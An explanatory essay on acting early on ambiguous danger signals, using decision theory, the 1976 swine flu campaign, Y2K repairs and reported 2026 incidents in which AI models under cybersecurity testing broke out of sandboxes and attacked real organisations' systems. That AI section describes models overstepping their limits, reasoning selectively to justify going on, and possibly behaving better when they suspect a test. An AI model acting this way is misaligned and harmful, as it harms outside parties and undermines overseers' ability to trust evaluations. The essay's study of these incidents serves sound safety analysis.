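# The costs of false alarms when acting early on ambiguous signs of AI danger

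## The choice between false alarms and missed dangers

Governments and AI companies sometimes have to decide whether to restrict an AI system before anyone can show that it is dangerous, such as when a test gives an alarming result or a model does something its makers did not expect. Restricting a harmless system wastes money, holds back a useful product and may make the public slower to believe the next warning. If the danger is real, waiting for better evidence can let people come to harm. Health officials, volcanologists and engineers faced this choice long before AI developers did, and much of what anyone knows about it comes from them.

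Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early risk adopting ineffective or harmful measures that may be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime. The evidence is already robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while for others it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave open how much evidence is enough.

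### Four outcomes, and what people call overreaction

How such a decision turns out depends on whether the danger was real and whether anyone acted.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Averted danger, if the action works | False alarm |
| **Wait** | Miss | Nothing happens, at no cost |

An official who acts on weaker signs will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and waiting for stronger signs has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

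People looking back tend to use the word "overreaction" for several different things, including false alarms and averted dangers. A false alarm is a warning or protective action against a danger that did not exist. An averted danger was real but did no harm because people acted. The two look alike from outside, since in both cases somebody spent a great deal and then nothing happened. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the action, and often there is no comparable place or group that did nothing.

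A response is disproportionate when it is larger, faster or harder to undo than the evidence warranted, whether or not the danger was real. A government that shuts every school over a real but mild illness has responded disproportionately. Clearing a building because a smoke detector went off is proportionate, even if the cause turns out to be burnt toast.

The outcome of a decision does not settle whether the decision was a good one. A family that insures a house which never burns down has made no mistake, and a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely has still driven badly. The people deciding faced a range of possible outcomes, some more probable than others, and hindsight shows only the one that happened. It is therefore fair to judge them by what they knew at the time and what they could have found out with reasonable effort. People who did not look for evidence have a weak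 defence when they say they could not have known.

### When acting is worth it

The trade between the two errors has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given everything known so far. Let *C* be the cost of acting when there is no danger, and *N* the net benefit of acting when there is one, meaning the harm prevented less the cost of the action. If waiting counts as zero, the expected value of acting is

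*pN* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *pN* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *N*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of danger above which the measure is worth taking. If *C* and *N* are equal, the threshold is one half. It falls as the potential loss from waiting grows.

Suppose that a needless action loses 1 unit, a needed one yields a net benefit of 99, and the danger starts with a probability of 0.5%. The threshold for acting is then 1%. Acting at 0.5% would lose half a unit on average, so waiting is right. Now a warning sign appears that is five times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, so odds of 1:199 become 5:199, a probability of about 2.5%. This is above the threshold, so acting is now right.

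Yet 199 of every 204 such alarms will be false, or about 40 in every 41. Over 41 alarms, the decision-maker loses 40 units on the false ones and gains 99 from the real one, a net gain of 59. Anyone who judged the policy by the share of its alarms that were real would still consider it a serious failure.

From the same starting point, waiting is still the better choice if a signal's likelihood ratio is below about 2, and many AI safety tests produce ratios of that size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model that gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is barely reassuring. A single harmful output has a ratio of 1.54, which would raise the example's 0.5% probability to less than 0.8%. Kaur also points out that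 a test's success rate against dangerous models means little without its success rate against safe ones. A procedure that draws harmful output from both kinds 90% of the time provides no evidence. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, a single trial shifts the odds ninefold.

*N* has to allow for the chance that the action fails. If the measure in the example had an even chance of working, *N* would drop from 99 to 49 and the threshold would double to 2%. *C* should include any damage a false alarm does to later warnings, which raises the threshold. A partial measure with a smaller *C* has its own threshold.

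*C* covers several kinds of cost:

- Direct spending is the easiest to count, because vaccines, repairs and evacuations come with invoices.
- Delayed benefits fall on people who would have used the restricted thing sooner, and who may never learn what they missed.
- Side effects are the harms that the protective measure itself causes, such as a reaction to a vaccine or wages lost in an evacuation.
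- Lost credibility attaches to the people and institutions that gave the warning, and may weaken their next one.
- Powers that outlast the scare stay with an agency after the reason for granting them has gone.

### The 2026 test incidents

With AI, *p* is often the hardest quantity to estimate, and incidents in the summer of 2026 show why. Developers test the hacking ability of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, by having them retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 30 July, reported that three of the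 company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had a similar experience in the same month, though its testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Willison (2026) quotes its incident report, which lists 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 test attempts. The institute described these attempts as unsuccessful and knew of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the cases occurred in the 43 runs that used its model Claude Mythos 5.

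Nobody disputed what the models had done, but it was unclear what this implied about their future behaviour. The incidents might have been an accident of badly sealed tests, which better engineering would fix, or a sign that the models would harm outsiders in other settings too. In July Anthropic leaned towards the first explanation, judging the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The exercise instructed the models to attack, and such exercises often include realistic detail, so a realistic target was not proof of a real one. The company also saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and the newest of the three had stopped when it recognised a real target. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the failure of operational security.

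On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the July reading. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, one of them newly found, and attributes them to two forms of misalignment. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep at a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic considered the incidents serious and called them "valuable warning shots", but said the models had stuck to their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide anything. It also thought the misaligned behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

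The evidence available by September was better than the July transcripts at distinguishing a model honestly misled by its instructions from one looking for an excuse to continue. The transcripts did little to separate the two, because both kinds of model would write that their surroundings were simulated. Later experiments tested situations in which they would behave differently. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during its incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%. Researchers also replayed one decision with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the exercise stayed near 45%. A model that was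 merely mistaken ought to have changed course. Mythos 5 reliably dropped its original plan only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the system was live.

This is fairly strong evidence against simple confusion, at least for Mythos 5. It still left room for other readings, several of which Anthropic raised itself:

- *Momentum.* A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This looks more like inertia in a long task than a settled willingness to do harm.
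- *Knowing misstatement.* Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The same tools can produce false descriptions, and the company did not treat their results as decisive.
- *One bad model.* In a simulated rerun Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% and 33% for two newer models. The company thinks that leaving certain alignment exercises out of its training was a mistake that probably contributed.
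- *Different faults in different models.* Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was part of the exercise, but attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. The third model, a research system, stopped of its own accord, though it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It also conceded that in July it had made overly strong claims about what the models believed, based on what they had written. That criticism is fair even given what people knew at the time, because the July post already reported that Mythos 5 had written that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, and had then written arguments dismissing that concern. Anthropic attributed the error to its wish to disclose quickly, but it could have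 done so without committing to a cause.

The UK institute's own investigation strengthened the case for biased reasoning, but it also showed that test results can be hard to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed their incident in simulation with seven models. Six frequently went ahead with an attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they answered that it would harm real people. The exception was the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, and the investigators think its better record may come partly from a greater suspicion that it was being tested. A good result can therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at spotting tests. Bad results are also ambiguous, because a model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct in these reruns. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators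 to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, which means accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers.

None of these investigations produced a probability for the formula, and the wider research literature does not supply one either. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits, such as strategic deception, that could lead developers to lose control of an AI system. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", but stress that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the event is. Weak evidence is thus compatible with either a high or a low *p*. No study in their review did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues add that, for the most dangerous traits, responsible researchers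 may never be able to run a test that does. If so, a policymaker who waits for conclusive evidence may not get it before the harm occurs.

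## The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign

Flu specialists in 1976 could not get conclusive evidence in advance either, because no laboratory test could show how deadly a new virus would be. They would find out only after people somewhere had died of it. When a new virus appeared at one army base that winter, the United States government decided to vaccinate the entire population before the next flu season. The pandemic it feared never came. The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Fineberg, a physician, interviewed the participants and read the files to write it for Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the programme.

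### The evidence in March

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, a training base in New Jersey. One recruit left his sickbed for a night march, collapsed and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious disease, identified swine flu in samples from him and three other men. Flu of this type had circulated almost entirely among pigs since the 1920s. Further tests brought the number of confirmed cases to 13.

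The army then tested other recruits' blood for antibodies, which the body makes in response to infection. The results implied that the virus had spread widely from person to person. Neustadt and Fineberg report that as many as 500 recruits may have caught it. Sencer and Millar (2006), two of the officials who ran the campaign, put the number at more than 200 in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Krause (2006), who directed the federal institute for infectious disease research at the time, gives about 200 in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. He also writes of "several" deaths and later of one or two, whereas Neustadt and Fineberg record only one.

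Human transmission was worrying because hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to this virus. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then circulating, a change known as an antigenic shift. Shifts had preceded the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic would follow any new shift. Finally, the virus resembled the one they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people, about half a million of them in the United States. Many of the dead had been healthy young adults.

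Other evidence suggested that the danger was smaller. Investigators searched the towns around Fort Dix, other army camps, the rest of the country and, through the World Health Organization (WHO), the rest of the world. They found no other outbreak, and they could trace every other case they found to pigs. Inside the base, the ordinary winter strain, A/Victoria, had displaced the new virus. Swine flu had been mild when it last circulated in people, and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had caused many of the deaths in 1918.

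Some of the alarm also rested on a weak theory. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected flu researchers, had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years and that another was due soon. He based this on three events, but a longer record that Neustadt and Fineberg cite contains ten definite pandemics in 250 years, 10 to 49 years apart.

### How the estimate changed on its way to the president

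On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met to consider the findings. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Kilbourne, who attended as a guest, thought one very likely. Nobody asked the members for a figure, and they did not volunteer one. They also did not separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be severe if it did. Someone who put each at 2% would have put the chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 at 1 in 2,500.

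Within two weeks these private odds had turned into something quite different:

- On 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo to his superiors in which he described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. He listed the death toll of 1918 among the facts.
- On 15 March David Mathews, then the health secretary, wrote to the budget director that projections showed the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".
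- On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that there was "a very real possibility" of an epidemic, though no one knew how serious it would be. He asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

Ford's wording was more careful than Mathews's, but neither man had an estimate. When Mathews asked for the probability, a deputy told him it was unknown. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, would not give Ford a number either, although he once offered "one to 99". He and Sencer were proud of refusing, because they thought it unscientific to put figures on a judgment.

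Mathews concluded that an unknown probability must at least be greater than zero, and that this was enough to justify action. By that reasoning, any probability above zero justifies action, which is right only if needless action has no downside. Reuel Stallones, a member of the advisory committee, made the same assumption when he explained the decision as a table of four outcomes. Public health suffered only if there was a pandemic and no vaccination programme. He counted a programme without a pandemic as no loss.

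Calling the probability "unknown" also made it hard to reconsider the campaign. In July, after months without another outbreak, Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Cooper answered that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week, but Ford had no earlier figure to compare with a new one.

Ford looked for dissent. On 24 March he met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. He then asked for objections and offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody came forward. Several of those present thought the event was staged. One told Neustadt and Fineberg that he later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait for a real threat. The committee member who had argued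 for something similar had not been invited.

### The stockpile proposal

That member was Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington. He wanted the government to make the vaccine but keep it in storage unless swine flu broke out again, mainly because he thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies. At the March meeting he asked what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question, and the committee never answered it.

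Alexander repeated the proposal in a letter to Sencer in April. He accepted that waiting carried some risk, but thought vaccination could still limit the later waves of a pandemic, and that the first wave would show which age groups were dying. By June, Sabin also supported the proposal. He wanted teams of trained volunteers in every area who could vaccinate their neighbours within a day or two of a signal from the CDC.

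The CDC objected that the virus could spread faster than people could be protected. People fall ill within days of catching flu, but the vaccine takes about two weeks to work, and air travel could carry the virus across the country in the meantime. In May the agency's staff tested the idea against the last two pandemics. Outbreaks had reached a third of the states 10 weeks after the virus was first isolated in the 1957 pandemic, and after 12 weeks in the 1968 one. With two weeks allowed for immunity to develop, vaccination would have to finish within 8 to 10 weeks to get ahead of a similar spread. The staff estimated that it would take at least 9 to 11 weeks. Money was not the obstacle, since a year's delay would add only $7–8 million.

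Neustadt and Fineberg find some of these assumptions too pessimistic, such as the staff's assumption that emergency clinics would close on Sundays. One state commissioner claimed that his state could have vaccinated its population in six weeks. But the campaign's record suggests that the CDC was, if anything, optimistic. In the second week of November, one of its busiest, the campaign vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, vaccinating 160 million would take 25 weeks. In an outbreak, more people would have volunteered to help and more would have been willing to be vaccinated, but relying on a stockpile would still have been risky against a fast-moving virus.

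Fear of blame also influenced the decision. Before it was made, a senior colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

Yet only the decision to produce the vaccine had to be made in March. Drug companies grow flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the batch for the coming season. Sencer and Millar explain that the roosters would normally go to slaughter at that point, after which production could not restart for several months. Vaccination could not begin before the summer, but Sencer presented manufacture and mass vaccination as a single "go or no go" choice.

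Others in the government accepted the package. James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, asked about ordering the vaccine first and choosing how to distribute it later, but someone at the health department told him the virus would spread too quickly for that. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make the president decide twice. Sencer may have feared that a cost-cutting budget office would block a second decision. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest he could have guarded against this with an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

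The WHO chose to wait. Consultants from 15 countries, meeting in Geneva on 7–8 April, recommended closer surveillance everywhere and contingency plans in poorer countries, and let countries that could make vaccine decide for themselves. The absence of cases abroad made waiting reasonable, but most countries also lacked the money or factories to copy the American programme, so their restraint is weak evidence that they judged the risk better than the United States did. Britain took a middle course, with a small stockpile and a programme for people at high risk, while Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population.

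### Liability, side effects and the halt

The American campaign first ran into trouble with insurers. In 1974 an appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against a vaccine maker that had not adequately warned the family of a child who caught polio. The insurers worried less about such awards than about the cost of fighting baseless claims from a population of 200 million. In June they announced that they would not cover the swine flu vaccine, and the manufacturers refused to bottle it.

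Congress had little sympathy for either industry. The deadlock broke only in early August, when a mysterious and deadly illness struck people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days swine flu seemed a possible cause. The CDC ruled it out by 5 August, but by then a bill to make the federal government the defendant in any claim was well advanced, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Sencer and Millar believe the dispute did lasting harm because it suggested to the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. The CDC had proposed a compensation law in January, before the Fort Dix outbreak, without success.

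Vaccination began on 1 October. The campaign excluded children because trials had shown that a single dose either failed to protect them or caused too many reactions. Cooper had told Congress that he hoped to reach 95% of Americans, but in an August poll only 53% said they intended to have the injection.

On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. Donald Millar, who managed the campaign at the CDC, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection by coincidence. Investigators cleared the vaccine, and the states resumed vaccination. CDC staff had expected deaths like these, but the agency had not prepared the states or the press for them, partly because it feared that a warning would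 discourage people from getting vaccinated.

More serious reports began in the third week of November, when a Minnesota doctor described a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes spreading paralysis and is sometimes fatal. A state official telephoned the CDC, but staff showed no interest in a single case. More cases soon appeared in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. By 14 December the agency knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people vaccinated in the month before they fell ill.

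Not every expert believed that the vaccine was responsible. But patients had to sign a consent form, and no one could yet tell them how large the risk was. There was also no epidemic in sight to justify taking that risk, so Ford agreed to suspend the campaign on 16 December. Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance of side effects, had expected some neurological complications from the start and considered Guillain-Barré one of the three most likely, but his superiors had not planned what to do if he found them.

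By January 1977 the CDC's data suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome about 11 times as likely. Neustadt and Fineberg give the risk as 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death as 1 in 2 million. The advisory committee estimated one additional case for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations. These early figures imply 200 to 400 extra cases and about 20 deaths among 40 million vaccinated people.

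Neustadt and Fineberg count more than 40 million vaccinated civilians, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign had reached, while Sencer and Millar say 45 million. Krause also gives 45 million but writes that the campaign had reached that total by October, which cannot be right because the campaign began on October 1.

The cost is also uncertain. Congress appropriated $135 million, but Sencer and Millar give a budget of $137 million. In *The Swine Flu Program*, Ahart (1977) testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the CDC had reported spending about $103 million. He warned that the total might far exceed the appropriation. One reason is that some costs fell on other budgets, as GAO's *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977) notes.

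The government also faced legal claims. By 15 December 1978 it had paid 11 of them, about $36,600 in total, according to GAO. Another 3,329 claimants had asked for $3.16 billion, and most of their cases were still pending. The campaign may also have harmed other health work. In December 1976 a CDC immunisation official reported that measles cases had risen 64% in a year and blamed the swine flu programme for taking resources away.

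### Diagnosis and defence

Neustadt and Fineberg reject the popular explanation that Ford was seeking votes. His advisers had warned him that he could not win politically, whether or not the pandemic came. Neustadt and Fineberg instead blame specialists who trusted theories built on very little evidence, and health officials who were determined to make their political superiors do the right thing. Several of these people also had their own causes. Kilbourne and Cooper, for example, hoped the campaign would teach the public the value of preventive medicine. As a result, officials committed themselves in March to more than they had to decide then, and they did not prepare for changing course.

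The GAO report behind Ahart's testimony, *The Swine Flu Program* (1977), addressed that last fault. Its one major recommendation, which Neustadt and Fineberg quote, was that the health department should set points for re-evaluating any programme that starts from very limited scientific data. Sencer replied that officials had in effect done this in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg think that only the December review might qualify, and that scheduling a date is not enough. Reviewers also need a written list of the original assumptions and an answer to Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan, and Ford had neither in July.

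Sencer and Millar still defended the programme thirty years later, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, because unneeded vaccine costs little compared with a pandemic. They answered the complaint that the virus had disappeared by spring by pointing to 1918, when an outbreak at Fort Riley, an army base in Kansas, came months before the disease spread widely in late summer. A quiet spring in 1976 therefore did not prove that the danger had passed. They conceded that Ford's personal involvement made the programme harder to modify or stop, and they called the decision to begin vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate".

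Sencer and Millar recall that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of the health secretary's staff introduced the comparison with it. But Sencer's own memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprint, lists the 1918 death toll as its second fact.

Krause calls the Fort Dix outbreak a false alarm, and the evidence supports him. The campaign cannot have averted a pandemic, because the virus had not spread in the eight months before the first injection and did not spread widely in countries that vaccinated few people or none. Krause also cites a calculation, not available in 1976, that each infected person would have passed the virus to only 1.1 or 1.2 others on average, too few for a major epidemic.

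The CDC's warning was nevertheless reasonable at the time, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a pandemic had come and been only as deadly as the one in 1968, which killed about 33,000 Americans, and that vaccinating everyone would have prevented 70% of the deaths. The vaccine would then have saved about 23,000 people. At the rate estimated in January 1977, Guillain-Barré syndrome would have killed about 100 of the 200 million vaccinated. Counting only deaths, the action threshold is therefore a pandemic probability of about 0.4%, well below the 2% that the more sceptical committee members had in mind. Including money, paralysis and lost trust would raise the threshold, but the risk Sencer acted on was not negligible.

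But this calculation compares vaccination only with doing nothing. The government could have made the vaccine, planned the clinics and decided in late summer whether to open them. Waiting would hardly have reduced protection, since no vaccine was available before then, and it would have given officials evidence from a flu season in the southern hemisphere.

Such a review might still have favoured vaccinating some people. In early autumn a researcher named Schoenbaum polled scientists about the risk. According to Sencer and Millar, his main finding was that vaccination would give the best return if limited to people over 25. Neustadt and Fineberg describe what appears to be the same poll as an academic exercise that played no part in the decision. The government's mistake was therefore more in promising in March to vaccinate everyone, a decision that could have waited until late summer, than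 in raising the alarm. That promise made the response disproportionate, even though ordering the vaccine was justified.

### The withheld vaccine and the CDC's reputation

The suspension also withheld the season's A/Victoria flu vaccine, meant for elderly and chronically ill people, because manufacturers had mixed it with the swine flu vaccine. On 29 January 1977, A/Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. Califano, who had just taken office, had to decide whether to release the combined vaccine despite its suspected link to paralysis.

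Califano put the question to a panel with chairmen from outside the flu profession, which met in public on 7 February with television cameras present. The next day he followed its advice and released the combined vaccine for people at high risk, while the vaccine against swine flu alone stayed in storage. Sencer and Millar remember him releasing a vaccine against A/Victoria only, but Califano wrote that the A/Victoria vaccine existed only in the combined form. His decision was much narrower than Ford's because it concerned an outbreak that had already begun and the people most likely to die of it. He also had an estimate of the side effect to weigh against the danger. The *New York Times*, whose editorials had attacked the original campaign, approved of his decision.

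Califano also replaced Sencer, partly because he thought the swine flu campaign had made Sencer less effective. The evidence of wider damage to the CDC comes mostly from people in and around government. A television network's science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". When the health department asked Congress in 1978 for a modest flu programme for people at high risk, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and perhaps positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but they acknowledged that nobody had good information about this.

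## The Y2K repairs and the dispute over their worth

Swine flu did not spread widely even in countries that vaccinated few people, which is good evidence that the 1976 alarm was false. Critics of the Y2K repairs, which prepared computers for the year 2000, make the same kind of comparison. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, the date passed without major disruption, and countries that had spent far less seemed to fare just as well. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted most of the money.

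### The fault and the cost of repairing it

From the 1950s onwards, programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would get 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. A pension system might then reject the person's claim or stop working.

The fault could also affect machinery. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a report for the US Commerce Department, Brown and Campbell (1999) explain that many industrial devices contain clock chips. Such a device might subtract one time from another to measure the flow through a pump or the interval between two trains. A device running at midnight could calculate an enormous or negative interval, but one that was switched off might never go wrong, because both readings would come from the same century.

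Correcting a fault was usually easy. Programmers could store the year as four digits or, as The Conversation describes, make the program treat 00 to 50 as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s. Most of the money went on finding faults and testing the repairs, which could introduce new errors. Union Pacific, an American railway, had 12 million lines of code to convert and expected the work to occupy 100 people for a year.

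Nobody knows the total cost. Organisations had no common way of counting it, and some of the money bought new equipment that they would have needed eventually anyway. The main estimates are:

- *World.* The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, put private spending at $200 billion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites $320 billion from the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist.
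- *United States.* Brown and Campbell estimate about $100 billion, or $365 a person. IDC's figure was $134 billion, and the consultancy Gartner's was $150–225 billion. The federal government accounted for about $8.5 billion. In 1996 some consultants had forecast a national bill of up to $300 billion, according to Nextgov (1999).
- *Australia.* The government's figure for the whole economy was A$12 billion, of which its own programme cost A$544 million. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Year 2000 Problem, Australia, Jun 1999* (1999) reports that businesses expected to spend about A$10 billion.

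The repairs also took money from other work. Australia's immigration minister complained that they had "savagely reduced" his department's budget, according to cabinet papers reported by the broadcaster SBS. But the work also gave many organisations their first full inventory of their computer systems. The US Department of Defense had not previously known how many critical systems it had.

### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

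Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, makes the most detailed criticism in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems and that a few critical systems deserved careful work. For everything else he would have preferred "fix on failure", which means correcting a program only after it goes wrong, as organisations do with most software faults.

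His main evidence is what happened to those who did little. Italy's coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only their critical systems. Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. In November a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some countries. Yet no country suffered serious disruption, and small firms and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few problems.

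Quiggin also argues that officials could have foreseen this. He relies on Gartner's forecast of when failures would occur, given in full in an earlier version of the paper (Quiggin 2004): 35% in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000. Some would occur before 2000 because programs process future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999. On these figures, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. He considers the evidence sufficient by early 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year.

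At least one government department was sceptical of the Y2K warnings before 2000. In March 1999 the Australian foreign ministry warned the cabinet that up to half of the world's companies and governments might suffer a critical failure. The Treasury called the submission "overly pessimistic" and expected only a small economic effect, according to cabinet papers covered in The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

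The argument from 1999 is weaker than Quiggin suggests. If critical failures happen independently, at an average of three a year, there is still a 5% chance of a year with none, so the absence of critical failures in 1999 could not rule out five or six in 2000. Failures in 1999 were also likely to be milder. Brown and Campbell point out that early errors tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can often do without for a while. Many systems that ran smoothly that year had already been repaired, so they were poor evidence of how unrepaired ones would perform.

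Changing course in mid-1999 to fix systems only when they failed would also have saved less than the total cost suggests. Australian businesses had spent about 75% of their expected Y2K budget by June 1999, so they could have saved at most about a quarter of it.

Quiggin explains the spending mainly by the way organisations assign blame. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened but might face blame or a lawsuit if a system failed, while one who recommended repairing everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success. In the formula for the action threshold, *C* was large for the organisation but close to zero for the manager, who would therefore favour repairs even if the danger was very unlikely.

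Quiggin thinks the law made this worse in the United States, where juries have little sympathy for organisations that knowingly ignore a small risk. Jurors could easily understand Y2K, and an organisation with enough money could remove the fault completely, so it would have struggled to defend a decision not to. Other English-speaking countries had similar laws, and people there read the same alarming news. Predictions that civilisation would collapse also contributed, because they made comprehensive repair look moderate. He gives less weight to lobbying by computer consultants, who he thinks exploited an existing fear.

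This account explains why officials would have repaired too much if the danger was small, but it is not evidence that the danger was small. Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries responded on a large scale is also doubtful. Sweden ranked highest in the International Y2K Cooperation Center's spending index, and some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

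### Faults found and failures that occurred

Defenders of the repairs point first to the faults organisations found. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) quotes a senior computing manager at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, who said the tills and crucial parts of the supply chain would have "stopped dead" without the repairs. In the Australian survey, 61% of businesses had assessed their systems, and about a third of those had found problems that might disrupt operations. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down during Y2K tests on 29 December 1999.

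In a comment on a later article by Quiggin, a reader who had written software for medical laboratories recalled finding faults that would have affected a company that tested samples for millions of patients in Queensland. A stoppage would have been serious because samples perish and some results are urgent. People who worked on the repairs have a reason to think them necessary, but the two-digit arithmetic makes such reports believable.

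Some faults escaped the repairs. The Senate committee lists many problems reported after the date change, including:

- A ground station for American intelligence satellites failed shortly after midnight, Greenwich time. Goodwin writes that the satellites were out of action for hours.
- A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, by one day.
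- A court computer in Bari, Italy, erased data from 1999.
- A system failure at a Ukrainian nuclear power plant cut electricity generation by 45%.
- Dialysis machines failed in Egyptian hospitals.

The committee took these reports from sources it considered reliable but could not check each one or firmly attribute it to Y2K. In some cases the repairs themselves caused the trouble. Manatee County in Florida sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after a Y2K fix went wrong. Accounts of the more alarming failures differ. Goodwin writes that safety systems failed at ten nuclear power stations around the world. The committee lists faults at nuclear plants in several countries, but describes those at seven plants as minor and outside the safety systems, and those at two Spanish plants as non-critical.

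These failures show that the fault was real, but they also give Quiggin some support. The committee found that organisations corrected most of them quickly and that none caused serious disruption.

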